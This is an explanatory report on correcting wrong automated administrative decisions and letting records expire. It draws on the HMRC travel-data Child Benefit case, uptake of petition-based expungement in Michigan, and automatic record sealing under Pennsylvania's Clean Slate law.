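# Reversibility in AI-driven administrative decisions: correcting errors and letting records expire

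## What it takes to reverse a decision about a person

An administrative decision is a decision that a public body, or a private body running a public programme, makes about one person's rights, benefits, debts or status. Agencies increasingly use software to make such decisions or to help officials make them. Some of that software applies fixed rules, and some uses machine learning, in which a program works out its own scoring formula from past cases. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, by the legal scholar Ferrari Zumbini, compares countries including Germany, Italy, the United States and China and finds none that exempts a machine's decision from court review. Ferrari Zumbini adds that a formal right to challenge a decision does little for someone who lacks the information to use it. Reversibility concerns whether, in practice, wrong decisions and their consequences are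 undone and old records stop counting when the law says they should.

Joan Pettifer, an invented claimant, receives a monthly child allowance. She books a flight abroad but cancels after the airline has sent its passenger list to the border agency, whose database now shows that she left the country and never came back. The benefits agency's software checks its claimants against that database and puts a fraud flag on her claim. The agency stops the allowance, bills her for a year of past payments and sends her file, including the flag, to the housing agency. Another program raises her fraud-risk score because of the flag. A year later, when she owes three months' rent, engineers use her case, labelled "fraud", to train the next version of that program.

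In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments on the basis of plain data matching, with no machine learning. It had asked the Home Office, the interior ministry, which claimants seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The travel data record what passengers intended, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout, suspending payment as it opened each one and writing to ask for proof of residence. The report estimates that 38 percent of the matches HMRC investigated were ineligible claimants, while 59 percent either proved eligible or dropped out after a payroll check. In *Calls for inquiry*, The Detail, a news site in Northern Ireland, reported on a mother whose record showed a flight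 she had never checked in for. She was in hospital with sepsis at the time.

### Five things to undo

Reversing the decision about Pettifer means undoing five separate things, and no single office controls all of them.

1. The source record is the original entry from which others make copies and scores. Here it is the border agency's line saying that she left. If it stays wrong, the next round of matching will flag her again, even after the benefits agency has apologised and paid.
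2. Copies sit in the files of the benefits agency and the housing agency. A change to the original does not reach them unless somebody sends it on.
3. Derived data means anything computed from the source record, such as the fraud flag and the risk score. The score keeps its old value until someone runs the program again.
4. Trained models carry the wrong label in another form. Pettifer's case has slightly shifted a formula that now scores strangers, and fixing the label in the training file does nothing to the model already in use. Engineers have to retrain it or try machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen training data without retraining from scratch.
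5. Consequences in the person's life include the missing allowance, the debt and the rent arrears. An agency can refund money years late. It cannot easily give back a flat.

Propagation means carrying a correction or deletion from the source record to every copy, score, model and decision that used it. It often fails unnoticed because each office can truthfully report that its own file is in order.

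### Correction, expiry, erasure, sealing and redress

Correction changes a wrong entry or decision so that it agrees with the facts and the law. Re-adjudication means deciding cases again, singly or in bulk, after an agency finds an error. Redress repairs harm already done, through measures such as refunds and compensation. Pettifer needs both correction and redress, but a person can receive one without the other. HMRC restored payments automatically to about 40 percent of the eligible claimants by mid-November 2025, but it paid compensation only to those who could show financial loss or distress.

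Expiry differs from correction because the record may be accurate. A record expires at the end of its retention period, when the holder must delete it or stop using it. The person is affected by how far back a system's checks go, and that can change by accident. HMRC's pilot used 12 months of travel history, but the rollout used five years. HMRC had not planned the change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the rate of matches stayed about the same. A family could therefore lose its payments in 2025 over a trip that was too old to count in 2024.

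Erasure deletes data that are wrong, out of date or unlawfully held. Sealing, a term from American criminal records, keeps the record but hides it from most users. Expungement removes the record or treats it as removed. State laws use "sealing" and "expungement" inconsistently, and the law professor Colleen Chien treats them as interchangeable.

Erasing a record too early can hurt the person the erasure is meant to protect. Pettifer may want her file gone, but it is also her proof that the agency owes her money. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations that followed a workshop on government AI, argues that an agency must be able to reproduce a past decision from the same inputs when someone challenges it. That requires keeping old versions of the software and the data. So it makes sense to prove the error and repair the harm before erasing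 the record.

### Decisions a system makes and decisions it informs

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), a philosophical paper, defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. For simplicity, it covers only fully automated decisions and excludes cases where a model advises a human. Those excluded cases include much of public administration, partly because the law limits full automation. Germany allows it only where the official would have no discretion. Italy's 2025 law allows AI only to support decisions and makes a human solely responsible for the outcome. Spain defines an automated act as one with no direct involvement by a civil servant.

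These labels can hide who is really deciding. Landau and colleagues give the example of a system that assigns an applicant a credit score of 580 and a loan officer who may approve only scores above 580. The officer signs the refusal, but the score determines it. HMRC's process was partly similar, because its policy was to suspend the payment whenever it opened an enquiry. In the pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of continuing work in Britain, which removed 12 percent of matches before anyone lost money. For the rollout HMRC had only temporary staff, judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end. HMRC then stopped payments with much less human judgement than before, although the law had not changed.

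Someone in Pettifer's position may never learn that software was used in an "informed" decision about her. This is a practical problem because the first item on Ferrari Zumbini's list of what an effective appeal needs is knowing that an algorithm played a part.

### What fixed-rule systems can teach about machine learning

Many of the best-documented failures involve fixed rules, but they are still good evidence about machine learning. Both kinds of system feed into the same administrative process, which may involve a letter, a deadline, a debt collector, or a file sent to another office. That process mostly determines whether an error gets corrected. Landau and colleagues had a related reason for making their recommendations apply to any technology. They expect many of the systems in use a decade on to be simple.

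An agency can read a fixed rule, and if it finds that one line misstates the law, it can list everyone that line affected and decide their cases again. With machine learning, as Ferrari Zumbini describes it, the authority knows the input and the output but has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards, often by looking for patterns across many decisions. Fixed rules also do not learn, so cases about them offer no evidence on how to remove the effect of a wrong label from a trained model.

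The remaining difference concerns what counts as an error. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set it out formally in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Let *p* be the probability, given the true facts about a person, that she has the property the agency cares about. The agency's rule is to act when *p* is greater than a threshold *τ*, but it can't observe *p*, so it uses a model's estimate computed from the facts on file. The facts may be wrong, the estimate may be wrong, and even when both are right, the person may not have the property. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and 1,000 people each have a true probability of fraud of 0.95. If the facts on file and the model's estimates are correct, the agency flags all 1,000, and about 50 of them are innocent.

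A rule that applies the legal test directly, such as an income limit, gives the correct answer when its facts and code are correct, but a fixed rule that relies on a proxy can still be wrong. For example, when a missing return journey in travel data was used as a proxy for living abroad, people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland over the land border looked as if they had never returned.

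Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence should lead a decision-maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision: false facts about the person, equally good models that disagree about her, and evidence the model ignored that settles the question. Pettifer could use the first (she never boarded) and the last (her payslips). They also show that the usual explanations of a model's output, such as the smallest change to her details that would have altered the result, reveal at most that the model errs somewhere near her case. The argument is weak because it relies on agencies to honour their own standards. The researchers note that decision-makers often have little incentive to hand over evidence against their decisions.

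### How many errors get corrected

Most systems of correction are petition-based: a person gets relief only by applying for it. The share of wrong decisions that such a system corrects is a product of four shares:

share corrected = (learn of the error) × (apply) × (granted) × (propagated)

Each factor is a share of the people who passed the previous step. Suppose, for illustration, that an agency has made 5,000 wrong decisions and the factors are 40, 30, 80 and 90 percent. Then 2,000 people learn of the error, 600 appeal, 480 win, and the correction reaches every place it should for 432 of them, or 8.6 percent of the original 5,000. The agency could still accurately report that four out of five appeals succeed.

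Improving the early factors could raise the total the most. Granting every application would alone raise it from 432 to 540. Doubling the share who apply would alone raise it to 864, and telling everyone about the error would alone raise it to 1,080.

The alternative is automatic relief, which needs no application. Automated relief is carried out by software. Either can exist without the other, since a clerk can correct old files unasked and a program can rule on petitions. If software finds 70 percent of the 5,000 errors and 90 percent of those corrections propagate, 3,150 people get a full correction. The software could match the petition system by finding fewer than one error in ten. The errors it misses will not be random, though. HMRC's payroll check, for example, could clear employees but not the self-employed, who do not appear in the payroll system. The 3,150 figure also ignores correct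 decisions that the software reverses by mistake.

The invented 8.6 percent is close to measured rates. In *America's Paper Prisons*, Chien (2020) studied American laws that let people shorten sentences, regain the vote or clear criminal records, and found that fewer than 10 percent of those eligible for petition-based relief had received it. In Michigan, the figure for clearing convictions was 6.5 percent. She calls the difference between the people entitled to relief and those who obtain it the uptake gap. It is hard to measure because clearing a record removes it from view. In her example, 100 people in a fictitious state are eligible to clear a conviction and 20 do so, a gap of 80 percent. A researcher who arrives the next day finds 80 eligible people and no trace of the other 20.

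Sociologists of law have long asked why so few people apply. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) divided the path to a complaint into naming (recognizing that one has been injured), blaming (holding someone responsible) and claiming (asking that party for a remedy). They argued that most people drop out before any institution hears from them, and suspected that reforms at the late stages, such as waiving court fees, mainly help those who have already got that far. Their article offers a framework and takes its numbers from earlier surveys, but it fits what Landau and colleagues report about benefit cuts, where people on low incomes face confusing paperwork, few free lawyers and hours away from work or caring.

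By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each, and it pointed out to the auditors that complaints and compensation had stayed low. The National Audit Office, in *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud*, counted more than 8,000 eligible claimants whose child benefit had stopped without warning. Most of them may have lost little, but the compensation total is almost no guide to the harm, because a scheme that pays only those who apply and prove their loss would pay out little either way.

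### Why decisions become final

Although wrong decisions are seldom corrected, there are good reasons for the law to limit when a decision can be reopened. People plan around settled decisions, including favourable ones, and a family that won a benefit years ago has an interest in the agency not reviewing it. Other people may also have come to depend on the result. Appeal periods therefore end, and after that a decision normally stands even if it was wrong.

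*An administrative body may be required to re-examine decisions* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2004) describes how the European Union's highest court applied the principle in a case about poultry exports. A Dutch board made Kühne & Heitz, a company in the Netherlands, repay export subsidies after deciding it had used the wrong customs category. The company lost its final appeal in 1991. Three years later, in another case, the Court of Justice interpreted the customs rules as the company had. In Kühne & Heitz's case, the Court held that European law imposes no general duty to reopen final decisions. It ordered a review only because Dutch law allowed reopening, the last national court had misread European law without consulting the Court of Justice, and the company had complained as soon as it learned of the new ruling. The board still had to protect third parties when reviewing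 its decision.

For American pensions and disability benefits, the Social Security Administration's *Conditions for reopening* allows the agency to reopen a decision for any reason within 12 months of the first notice and for good cause within four years. A few grounds have no time limit, including fraud and the discovery that a person recorded as dead is alive. These rules would work badly for someone in Pettifer's position. An agency that wrongly believed she had committed fraud could reopen her old award in any year. After four years, her own nearest ground for reopening would be a clerical error or one apparent on the face of the evidence, and a false travel entry looks normal on its face. The time limits run from the date of the notice, even if she discovers the error later. She can still ask the agency to reopen the case, but under the Social Security Administration's *Reopening Final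 Determinations or Decisions Under the Rules of Administrative Finality* she cannot appeal if it refuses.

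## Michigan: clearing a criminal record by petition

Michigan's 6.5 percent figure comes from the first study to measure how many people use an expungement law. People filled in forms, and judges ruled on them without software. The case is still relevant to automated decisions because it provides measured values for the early factors in the formula above, and because it led other researchers to ask whether a correction that arrives years late repairs anything.

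Researchers normally can't see cleared records, but Prescott and Starr (2019) obtained them for *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* through an agreement with the state. Michigan gave them criminal histories without names, including convictions that courts had expunged (or "set aside", the term in Michigan law), and matched the histories to wage records from its unemployment insurance agency.

### Counting the people who qualified

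Michigan's rule did not change from 1983 to 2011, and it was mechanical enough for the researchers to apply themselves. To qualify, a person had to have only one conviction in their lifetime, on a single charge, and had to wait five years after sentencing or release from incarceration, whichever came later. The law excluded traffic offences, sex offences and felonies that could carry a life sentence. Oddly, someone with one violent felony could qualify, but someone with two minor misdemeanours never could.

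In a shorter account, *The Power of a Clean Slate* (2020), Prescott and Starr describe selecting almost 10,000 people who were convicted between January 1999 and May 2001 and met these conditions five years later. They excluded anyone sentenced to incarceration so that the five-year waiting period began at sentencing for everyone. Within five years of becoming eligible, 6.5 percent of the group obtained an expungement.

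The data lack a few dates and all convictions outside Michigan, so some people who looked eligible were not. Prescott and Starr reran the calculation under different assumptions and believe the figure is accurate to within one or two percentage points. Most people who ever clear a record do so in the first five years, and Prescott and Starr estimate that lifetime uptake is below 12 percent. Uptake seems to be even lower among people who had been incarcerated.

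Chien, who calls such shortfalls in criminal justice the "second chance gap", found the same pattern in California. In 2014, voters there passed Proposition 47, which let people have certain drug and theft felonies reduced to misdemeanours. Proposition 64, passed in 2016, legalised cannabis and allowed older cannabis convictions to be reduced or dismissed. Chien estimated uptake under the two laws at 3 to 9 percent. Because California's remedies and courts differ from Michigan's, Michigan's low figure is unlikely to be due to something peculiar to its forms.

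### Few applied, and most who applied succeeded

Michigan judges had wide discretion, since under the statute a court "may" grant a request if doing so was "consistent with the public welfare". But the Michigan State Police told Prescott and Starr that about 75 percent of recent applications succeed. If that rate held for the group they followed, in which 6.5 percent obtained relief, then about 8.7 percent applied (6.5 ÷ 0.75) and about 91 percent did not. Granting every application would have raised the share who obtained relief by only about two percentage points.

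The 75 percent figure comes from conversations and describes later years, but even if judges had refused half of all applications, 87 percent of eligible people would still not have applied. Some people probably stay away because they expect a refusal, so judges' discretion may reduce the number of applications.

Prescott and Starr interviewed lawyers and advocates who work on expungement about why eligible people did not apply. The interviewees said that many do not know the law exists or that it covers them, and few have a lawyer to tell them. Those who do know face an application with 11 instructions, several of which contain more than one task. Applicants have to obtain fingerprints and copies of their records, mail documents, visit a police station, and make more than one trip to a courthouse. Some may have to face their victims. The direct cost is about $100, not counting travel and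 lost hours of work. The lawyers said the process can be frightening for people who have had bad experiences with police and courts.

The study did not include a survey of people who did not apply, so it cannot show how many were unaware of the option and how many gave up. People with felonies applied far more often than people with misdemeanours, and people were especially likely to obtain an expungement after losing a job or taking a cut in pay. This suggests that many put up with a record until it caused them problems. The pattern complicates the later question of how expungement affects wages.

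Help with applications has increased the number of expungements in Michigan. Charities and local governments have published do-it-yourself guides and held expungement fairs with a notary and a fingerprinting officer on site. In 2010 the state granted more than 2,000 expungements, over 60 percent more than in 2004, but its courts add about 300,000 convictions a year. Prescott and Starr calculate that even if uptake doubled, more than 80 percent of eligible people would still not receive an expungement. They conclude that only automatic expungement would reach the people the petition process misses.

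### Later arrests and convictions

Prescott and Starr followed more than 20,000 people after their expungements and found few new offences. Within five years, police had arrested 7.1 percent of them and courts had convicted 4.2 percent. For violent crime, the shares were 2.6 and 0.6 percent. Even among people who had cleared a violent conviction, only 0.8 percent were convicted of another violent crime in that time. These findings bear on the argument, made by opponents of expungement, that the public needs to know who has a record.

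A group of people who had cleared their records had a lower arrest rate than the general public. Michigan police made about 6.6 arrests for every 100 adults in 2009 and 2010 combined, compared with 4.7 for every 100 people in the group over a similar period. People who cleared their records after ten years or more did little better than those who cleared them after five.

These figures cover an unusual group of people, who each had a single conviction and five clean years, completed the paperwork and satisfied a judge. Prescott and Starr accept that a wider or automatic scheme would probably show higher reoffending rates. They argue that policy should depend on whether the same people would offend more or less if their records stayed public. They expect these people would offend more, because unemployment and homelessness are associated with crime. They also doubt that a public record protects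 anyone, since an employer who turns an applicant away only moves the risk to somebody else. Both arguments are plausible, but the Michigan data don't test them. The data do show that hiding these particular records exposed the public to very little danger.

### Wage gains among people who applied

Within a year of expungement, recipients were 13 percent more likely to have some formal wages than their earlier trend predicted. They were about 23 percent more likely to average at least $100 a week in earnings, and their wages rose by about 23 percent. Most of the gain came from people with little or no work finding jobs. The gain stopped growing after a year but persisted.

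The calculation compares each recipient's earnings before and after expungement, adjusting for earlier trends and economic conditions in Michigan. This removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as schooling, but it can less easily account for why someone applied in a particular month. For example, a warehouse worker who normally earns $6,000 a quarter might lose shifts, drop to $4,000 and decide to clear an old conviction. If the shifts return a year later and earnings recover to $6,000, a before-and-after comparison would attribute the 50 percent increase to the expungement, even though it would have happened anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Michigan's applicants did tend to obtain expungements after a drop in earnings. Motivation causes a similar problem, because someone determined to find better work may petition the court and send out more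 job applications around the same time.

Prescott and Starr give two reasons for thinking that most of the earnings gain is real. Earnings began to rise when the expungement was granted, not when the typical recipient applied three to six months earlier. People who cleared their records within about a year of becoming eligible also gained nearly as much as everyone else, even though the timing of their applications depended more on when the waiting period ended than on any recent job loss.

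This addresses regression to the mean better than it addresses motivation. Someone who petitions to get a better job has good reason to wait until the record is cleared before looking for one, so any extra effort would also start when the order arrives. The early applicants still belong to the small minority who applied, and they may have been waiting eagerly to do so. Settling the question of motivation required clearing the records of people who had not petitioned.

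### San Joaquin County: relief without an application

Officials in San Joaquin County, California, used Proposition 47 to reduce old felony convictions to misdemeanours without requiring the people concerned to apply. They handled the cases in an order that was close to random with respect to people's careers. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) linked the reductions to federal tax data and could therefore test whether employment changed after a reduction whose timing the person had not chosen.

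People who had probably requested their reduction did better afterwards, much as in Michigan, but the larger group, whose records officials had reduced on their own initiative, did not. People in this group may not have known about the change and so kept avoiding employers who ran checks. To test this, the researchers told some of them about it in a field experiment, but this made no difference.

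The result weakens the case that anyone whose record the state clears can expect the 23 percent raise seen in Michigan. An agency could make the same mistake with its own appeals if it followed only the people who appealed and won. It would learn how determined people fare after a correction, but wrongly refused claimants who never appealed might fare quite differently.

San Joaquin is still an imperfect test, because the conviction was reduced from a felony to a misdemeanour but stayed on the record. In a survey of hiring staff, reported in the online appendix to a later study by Agan, Garin and colleagues (2025), 72 percent of the 382 respondents who knew how their firms ran background checks said the firm was more likely to hire someone with a misdemeanour than someone with a felony. But a person whom employers reject for having any record would gain nothing from a reduction.

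### When a record drops out of the background check

The later study, *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), covers laws that take records out of an employer's sight. Agan and colleagues linked court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Bexar County, Texas, to tax data and examined three of them:

- The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act stops background-check companies from reporting a charge that did not end in conviction once seven years have passed, if the job pays under $75,000 a year.
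- Maryland applies a seven-year limit to convictions too, for jobs paying under $20,000. That is a low ceiling, but people with records who worked in Maryland earned $14,000 a year on average.
- Pennsylvania's Clean Slate Law of 2018 had software seal charges that did not end in conviction, with no application.

The seven-year limits are expiry rules, and background check companies appear to follow the federal one. The researchers obtained more than 11 million charges from checks that one large company had run for 288 employers, and found no unproven charge older than seven years.

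Agan and colleagues measured how employment changes after a first charge before they studied the effect of removing a record. Their 2025 appendix gives the share of people with wages from an employer. The later columns are estimates that adjust for ageing and the state of the economy.

| First charge and outcome | Two years before | One year after | Five years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour, no conviction | 76.8% | 74.5% | 71.6% |
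| Misdemeanour conviction | 77.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| Felony, no conviction | 71.9% | 65.7% | 65.2% |
| Felony conviction | 69.0% | 56.5% | 58.7% |

Employment falls even when a case ends without a conviction, and five years later it has not recovered. The record may not be the only cause. Addiction or illness can lead to both an arrest and a lost job, and some people with felony convictions were in prison. But in earlier experiments, employers called back fewer applicants who reported a record, even if it was only a misdemeanour arrest, so the record probably causes part of the fall.

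To see whether expiry reverses the fall, Agan and colleagues followed each person's employment around the seventh year. Many people were still slowly recovering by then, so a simple rise would prove nothing. The test was whether employment rose faster than it already had been. Let *β₄* and *β₇* be the employment rate in years four and seven, each measured as a difference from year five. If the recovery continues in a straight line, *β₇* should equal −2*β₄*, because year seven lies twice as far from year five as year four does, on the other side. The departure from trend is therefore

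*d₇* = *β₇* + 2*β₄*

Suppose employment was half a point lower in year four than in year five, so *β₄* is −0.5. If that trend continued, employment would rise by one point from year five to year seven. If it does rise by one point, *d₇* is zero and the expiry of the record has added nothing. If it rises by three points, *d₇* is two.

For people whose charges never led to conviction, the researchers found no detectable departure from trend, either in the share with any wages or in the share earning above various thresholds. With roughly 200,000 people in these samples, they would probably have detected a large average effect. In Maryland, where convictions stop being visible after seven years, employment followed much the same path as in states where they stay visible, and if anything the recovery in Maryland was slowing.

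In Pennsylvania, Agan and colleagues compared young people whose records the state sealed in its first round, in 2019 and 2020, with young people whose records it left unsealed because they owed court fines and fees. The comparison covers 38,268 people and excludes Philadelphia, where few people owed fines. Sealing raised the share with any wages by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.3, so an effect much above one point is unlikely. Before the sealing, 82 percent of the group had wages, so a 13 percent improvement like the one measured in Michigan would have been nearly 11 points.

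This comparison also has weaknesses. The pandemic began while records were being sealed, and it may have affected people who owe fines differently. Even before the sealing, the two groups were diverging slightly on three of the seven measures, including the share earning over $15,000. The Pennsylvania result would be weak evidence alone, but it is more credible because the seven-year limits, which took effect in many different years and have none of these problems, gave the same result.

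Gig work was the exception. Seven years after a last charge or conviction, the share of people earning money through an online platform, usually a ride-hailing app, rose by 0.4 percentage points from a base of 0.3 percent. The share more than doubled, but the increase was only four people in a thousand. It was mainly among people with convictions, and it was about as large in states that allow companies to report old convictions as in Maryland. Agan and colleagues suspect that some platforms apply their own seven-year cut-off.

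### Why the change comes too late

A ride-hailing platform checks an applicant's record and asks for little else, while most employers also look at work history. Agan and colleagues base their explanation on this difference. In their account, a charge harms a person's job prospects early: the person loses a job, is out of work for a while and then takes whatever work is available. Clearing the record years later does not remove the gap in the work history, so it helps people find work only where the record was the main obstacle.

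Some of their other findings are consistent with this. After a first charge that did not lead to conviction, people moved out of manufacturing, finance and health care and into temporary agencies, construction and food service. Other research has found that employers call back fewer applicants from stopgap jobs. The damage seems to set in quickly, since sealing did not detectably help even people whose charges were only about 18 months old. Similarly, studies of medical debt found that relief more than a year late did not improve people's finances or mental health, whereas relief given before patients left hospital led them to use more health care.

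The researchers' survey of hiring staff adds a further reason. Half of the respondents said they would not hire an otherwise suitable candidate who had faced a misdemeanour drug charge in the previous year, even without a conviction. When the charge had been dismissed and was seven years old, 15 to 25 percent would reject the candidate, depending on the charge. Many employers have stopped caring about an old charge by the time the law hides it, so hiding it can change few decisions.

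This account of early damage remains a hypothesis. The researchers observed that employment fell early and that later removal did not reverse the fall, but they did not directly measure work histories or employers' reasons for rejecting people. The gig result is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but it is based on very few people.

### What the null results leave open

One objection is that the records never disappeared. Old news stories and copies in commercial databases can outlive a sealing order, and an employer who finds one online learns what the order was meant to hide. Agan and colleagues accept this but doubt that it explains their results, because most employers would have to be running such searches. In their May 2021 survey, 77 percent of the hiring staff who knew their firm's procedure said it used a background-check company, 11 percent said it used some other outside agency,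 and only 4 percent said it did its own checks. Those answers would not capture hiring managers who also look up applicants on a search engine, so the survey weakens the objection but does not rule it out.

Michigan's remedy was also stronger than the ones that produced no gain. A seven-year limit on reporting hides a conviction from one kind of report, whereas expungement in Michigan lifted legal bars to public jobs and occupational licences, let people keep silent about the conviction when applying for work, and protected employers from liability for ignoring it. The stronger remedy may well do more, but the best test outside the United States is discouraging. New Zealand automatically seals the records of people who go seven years without another conviction, and Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), as summarised by Agan and colleagues, found no effect on employment there either.

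The most serious objection to reading the null results as "clearing records does not help" is that an average can hide a real gain for a small group. Some people may apply because they know that only their record keeps them from a particular job or licence. If 6.5 percent of people with records are in this position, and clearing the record raises their chance of employment by 11 points while everyone else gains nothing, the average gain is 0.7 of a point (0.065 × 11). The Pennsylvania estimate cannot rule out a gain that small. The San Joaquin evidence does not settle the question either, since a gain among probable applicants and none among the rest would appear whether applicants' employment was already improving or their records had been holding them back.

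If applicants' job prospects were improving anyway, expungement does little for employment under any system. If their records were holding them back, a petition system reaches some of the people expungement can help, and automatic clearing would also reach any similar people put off by the forms. The notification experiment offers some evidence that there are not many of them, at least for felony reductions.

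Tax data also miss much of the harm a record does. They contain no tenancy applications and no measure of dignity or peace of mind, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge. *Clean slate laws boost the economy and public safety* (2026), a commentary from Brookings, an American research institute, says that such laws lower barriers to housing, licences, voting and public benefits as well as jobs. Its claim that they improve employment fits poorly with the evidence from people who did not apply. Its claim about housing may well be right, but the research on wages cannot test it.

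If the damage happens early, the obvious remedy is to clear records sooner. Agan and colleagues suggest studying immediate sealing, which they could not observe in their data. The newest evidence for it is thin. Among Black defendants in Pennsylvania, the 2025 estimates imply that sealing a brand-new charge would raise the share with wages by 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.5, and that the benefit would shrink as the charge aged. The 2.7-point estimate extrapolates to charges newer than any in the data. It is also one of many estimates for different groups and outcomes, a few of which would look promising by chance.

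Clearing records sooner also has a drawback. In Bexar County, a recent record, even without a conviction, strongly predicted another charge or conviction within five years. Six years after their last charge or conviction, people with records were no more likely to offend than a random member of the public. Records are therefore most informative to employers during the same years when hiding them might be most helpful to the people who have them.

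That trade-off applies only to accurate records. A false fraud flag like Pettifer's predicts nothing about her, however old it is, so an agency has no reason to wait before removing it. If the damage to her working life or tenancy happens in the first year, as the American evidence on employment suggests it might, correcting the flag in the fourth year may fix the file but little else.

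## Pennsylvania and after: sealing criminal records automatically

In 2018 Pennsylvania became the first American state to pass what campaigners call a Clean Slate law, under which the state finds and clears eligible records without any action by the person concerned. Sealing began in June 2019. By mid-2023 the state had sealed about 43 million records of some 1.2 million people, according to *Clean Slate, Dirty Data* (Chien, 2025), an audit of such laws. Other states followed. *Algorithmic Justice*, by Chen, Lageson and Adams, counts 27 states that clear at least some records without a petition. The laws in 13 of them, and in the District of Columbia, meet the campaigners' full standard, which covers misdemeanour convictions as well as arrests.

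Pennsylvania's software applies fixed rules, but the state's experience is relevant to AI-assisted decisions because it set out to change millions of old entries in several agencies' files. Outsiders have also measured part of what it missed. Blank fields and files that don't match would also hamper an agency trying to withdraw a wrong risk score from everyone who received one.

### Pennsylvania's monthly cycle

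A profile of the system that the Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for these laws, published in 2022 describes four steps.

1. **The courts' list.** Each month the Administrative Office of Pennsylvania Courts runs a program over the state's two case-management systems and picks out the charges that meet the legal test. A charge that ended without a conviction qualifies after 30 days. Convictions for summary offences, such as disorderly conduct, qualify after ten years, and so do many misdemeanours if the person has had no further conviction and owes no restitution to a victim. Felonies do not qualify.
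2. **The police check.** The courts send the list to the Pennsylvania State Police, who keep the state's criminal histories. The police match cases to their own files by offence tracking number, name, date of birth and social security number. They send back a list of cases that their files show to be ineligible and another of cases they cannot reliably match. The courts drop the ineligible cases from later batches, and clearing one of those takes a petition.
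3. **The order.** A trial judge can look through a report on the batch and then issues an order covering all of it.
4. **Suppression.** The courts take the charges off their public website and mark them as restricted on the screens that court staff use. The police stop releasing them to the public. Companies that buy court data in bulk receive a monthly file naming the cases they must remove from their own databases.

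These were the rules in October 2022, and the state has since passed another law, known as Clean Slate 3.0. Police, some licensing boards and the FBI can still see a sealed record. Employers of teachers and nursing-home staff use FBI checks, so these workers sometimes petition to expunge a record that the state has already sealed.

Most of the 43 million records are minor. By the end of October 2021 the state had sealed 20.6 million summary convictions, 16.8 million charges that ended without a conviction, and 106,444 misdemeanour convictions (less than 0.3 percent of the total). Pennsylvania also seals charge by charge, so one arrest can add several records to the count. Even so, the automatic process sealed more than fifty times as many misdemeanours as the 1,995 sealed by petition between 2018 and 2021.

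The system can work at this scale because people closely review only a small share of the records. The state police agreed in advance that the courts could seal summary convictions and charges without a conviction, so police review concentrates on misdemeanours. Pennsylvania's courts had also spent more than a decade moving their records into statewide electronic systems. The courts spent $3.8 million on the project and the police about $225,000, or roughly 11 cents in start-up costs for each record sealed by October 2021. A petitioner pays around $200 in court fees, plus $20 for a copy of the record.

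### How many records the state missed

Chien tested whether records that the law hides disappear from background checks. She obtained about 200,000 anonymous checks from one private company, from 2017 to mid-2018 and the first half of 2021. Most were of people applying for gig work. Five states in the data had enough cases and a law that automatically restricted charges without a conviction: Connecticut, Nebraska, New York, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Chien translated each law into a set of rules and counted the checks showing a charge that the state should have hidden. She chose charges without a conviction because the laws on them are older and simpler, so her results describe the easiest kind of record to clear.

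On average, 2 percent of checks in the five states showed a charge that should have been hidden, ranging from 0.1 percent in South Carolina to 5.3 percent in Nebraska. In six comparison states without such laws, roughly 35 percent of checks showed charges of the same kind.

The gap between 2 and 35 percent probably exaggerates what the laws achieved. Before Pennsylvania's law took effect its own rate was 7.2 percent, and Nebraska's was 16.0 percent, so these states already differed greatly from the comparison group. (Chien counted single charges in Pennsylvania and whole incidents elsewhere, which may explain part of the difference.) The change within each state is better evidence. Pennsylvania's rate fell from 7.2 to 2.1 percent, and Nebraska's from 16.0 to 5.3 percent. If the mix of applicants stayed the same, then

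share still visible = rate after the law ÷ rate before the law

which gives 29 percent for Pennsylvania and 33 percent for Nebraska. The two states therefore cleared about 71 and 67 percent of eligible records, compared with the 6.5 percent of eligible people who obtained relief by petition in Michigan.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about applicants. If the people seeking gig work in 2021 had fewer old dismissed charges than those of 2017, so that Pennsylvania's rate would have dropped to 5 percent without any law, then the law cleared 58 percent of eligible records, not 71. Nebraska's later figure is also based on only 647 incidents, about 34 of which should have been hidden. Nebraska's law may have worked better than that figure suggests, because it excludes people who are currently facing prosecution. A background check doesn't reveal that, so some of the apparent failures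 may have been correct. The evidence allows little more precision than saying that most eligible records were cleared, but well short of all.

Even if states cleared every eligible charge, many people would still have a conviction or some other entry on their record. Chien calculated that 66 percent of the people who benefited in Pennsylvania, and 47 percent in Nebraska, would then have nothing left on their record.

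### Known misses, two years later

Chien could not tell from anonymous checks whether the state had failed to hide a charge or the company had used an old copy. She needed the government's own records, which other researchers had already searched. For *Criminal Justice Record Clearing*, Greiner, Stubenberg and Danser copied the criminal cases on the state courts' public website for four western counties (Allegheny, which contains Pittsburgh, and rural Beaver, Butler and Lawrence) in early 2022, more than two years after sealing began. The state should already have hidden every eligible charge, but their program, which applied the legal test to each charge on the site, found about 200,000 that appeared eligible. The count left out charges whose outcome was unclear, so the true number may be higher.

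In the summer of 2024 Chien rechecked 400 of these records, all involving charges without a conviction, and found that 48 percent were still on the public website. The sample included only records the state had already missed, so the figure is not the share of all eligible records that Pennsylvania fails to seal. Suppose a state has 100,000 eligible charges and misses 10,000. If 48 percent of those are still visible two years later, 4,800 remain, or 4.8 percent of the original total.

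The figure is more useful as a measure of how well the system corrects its own omissions. About 30 monthly cycles had passed since the researchers copied the website, and nearly half of the missed records were still unsealed. The figure also shows that the government is responsible for at least some of the charges that wrongly appear in background checks.

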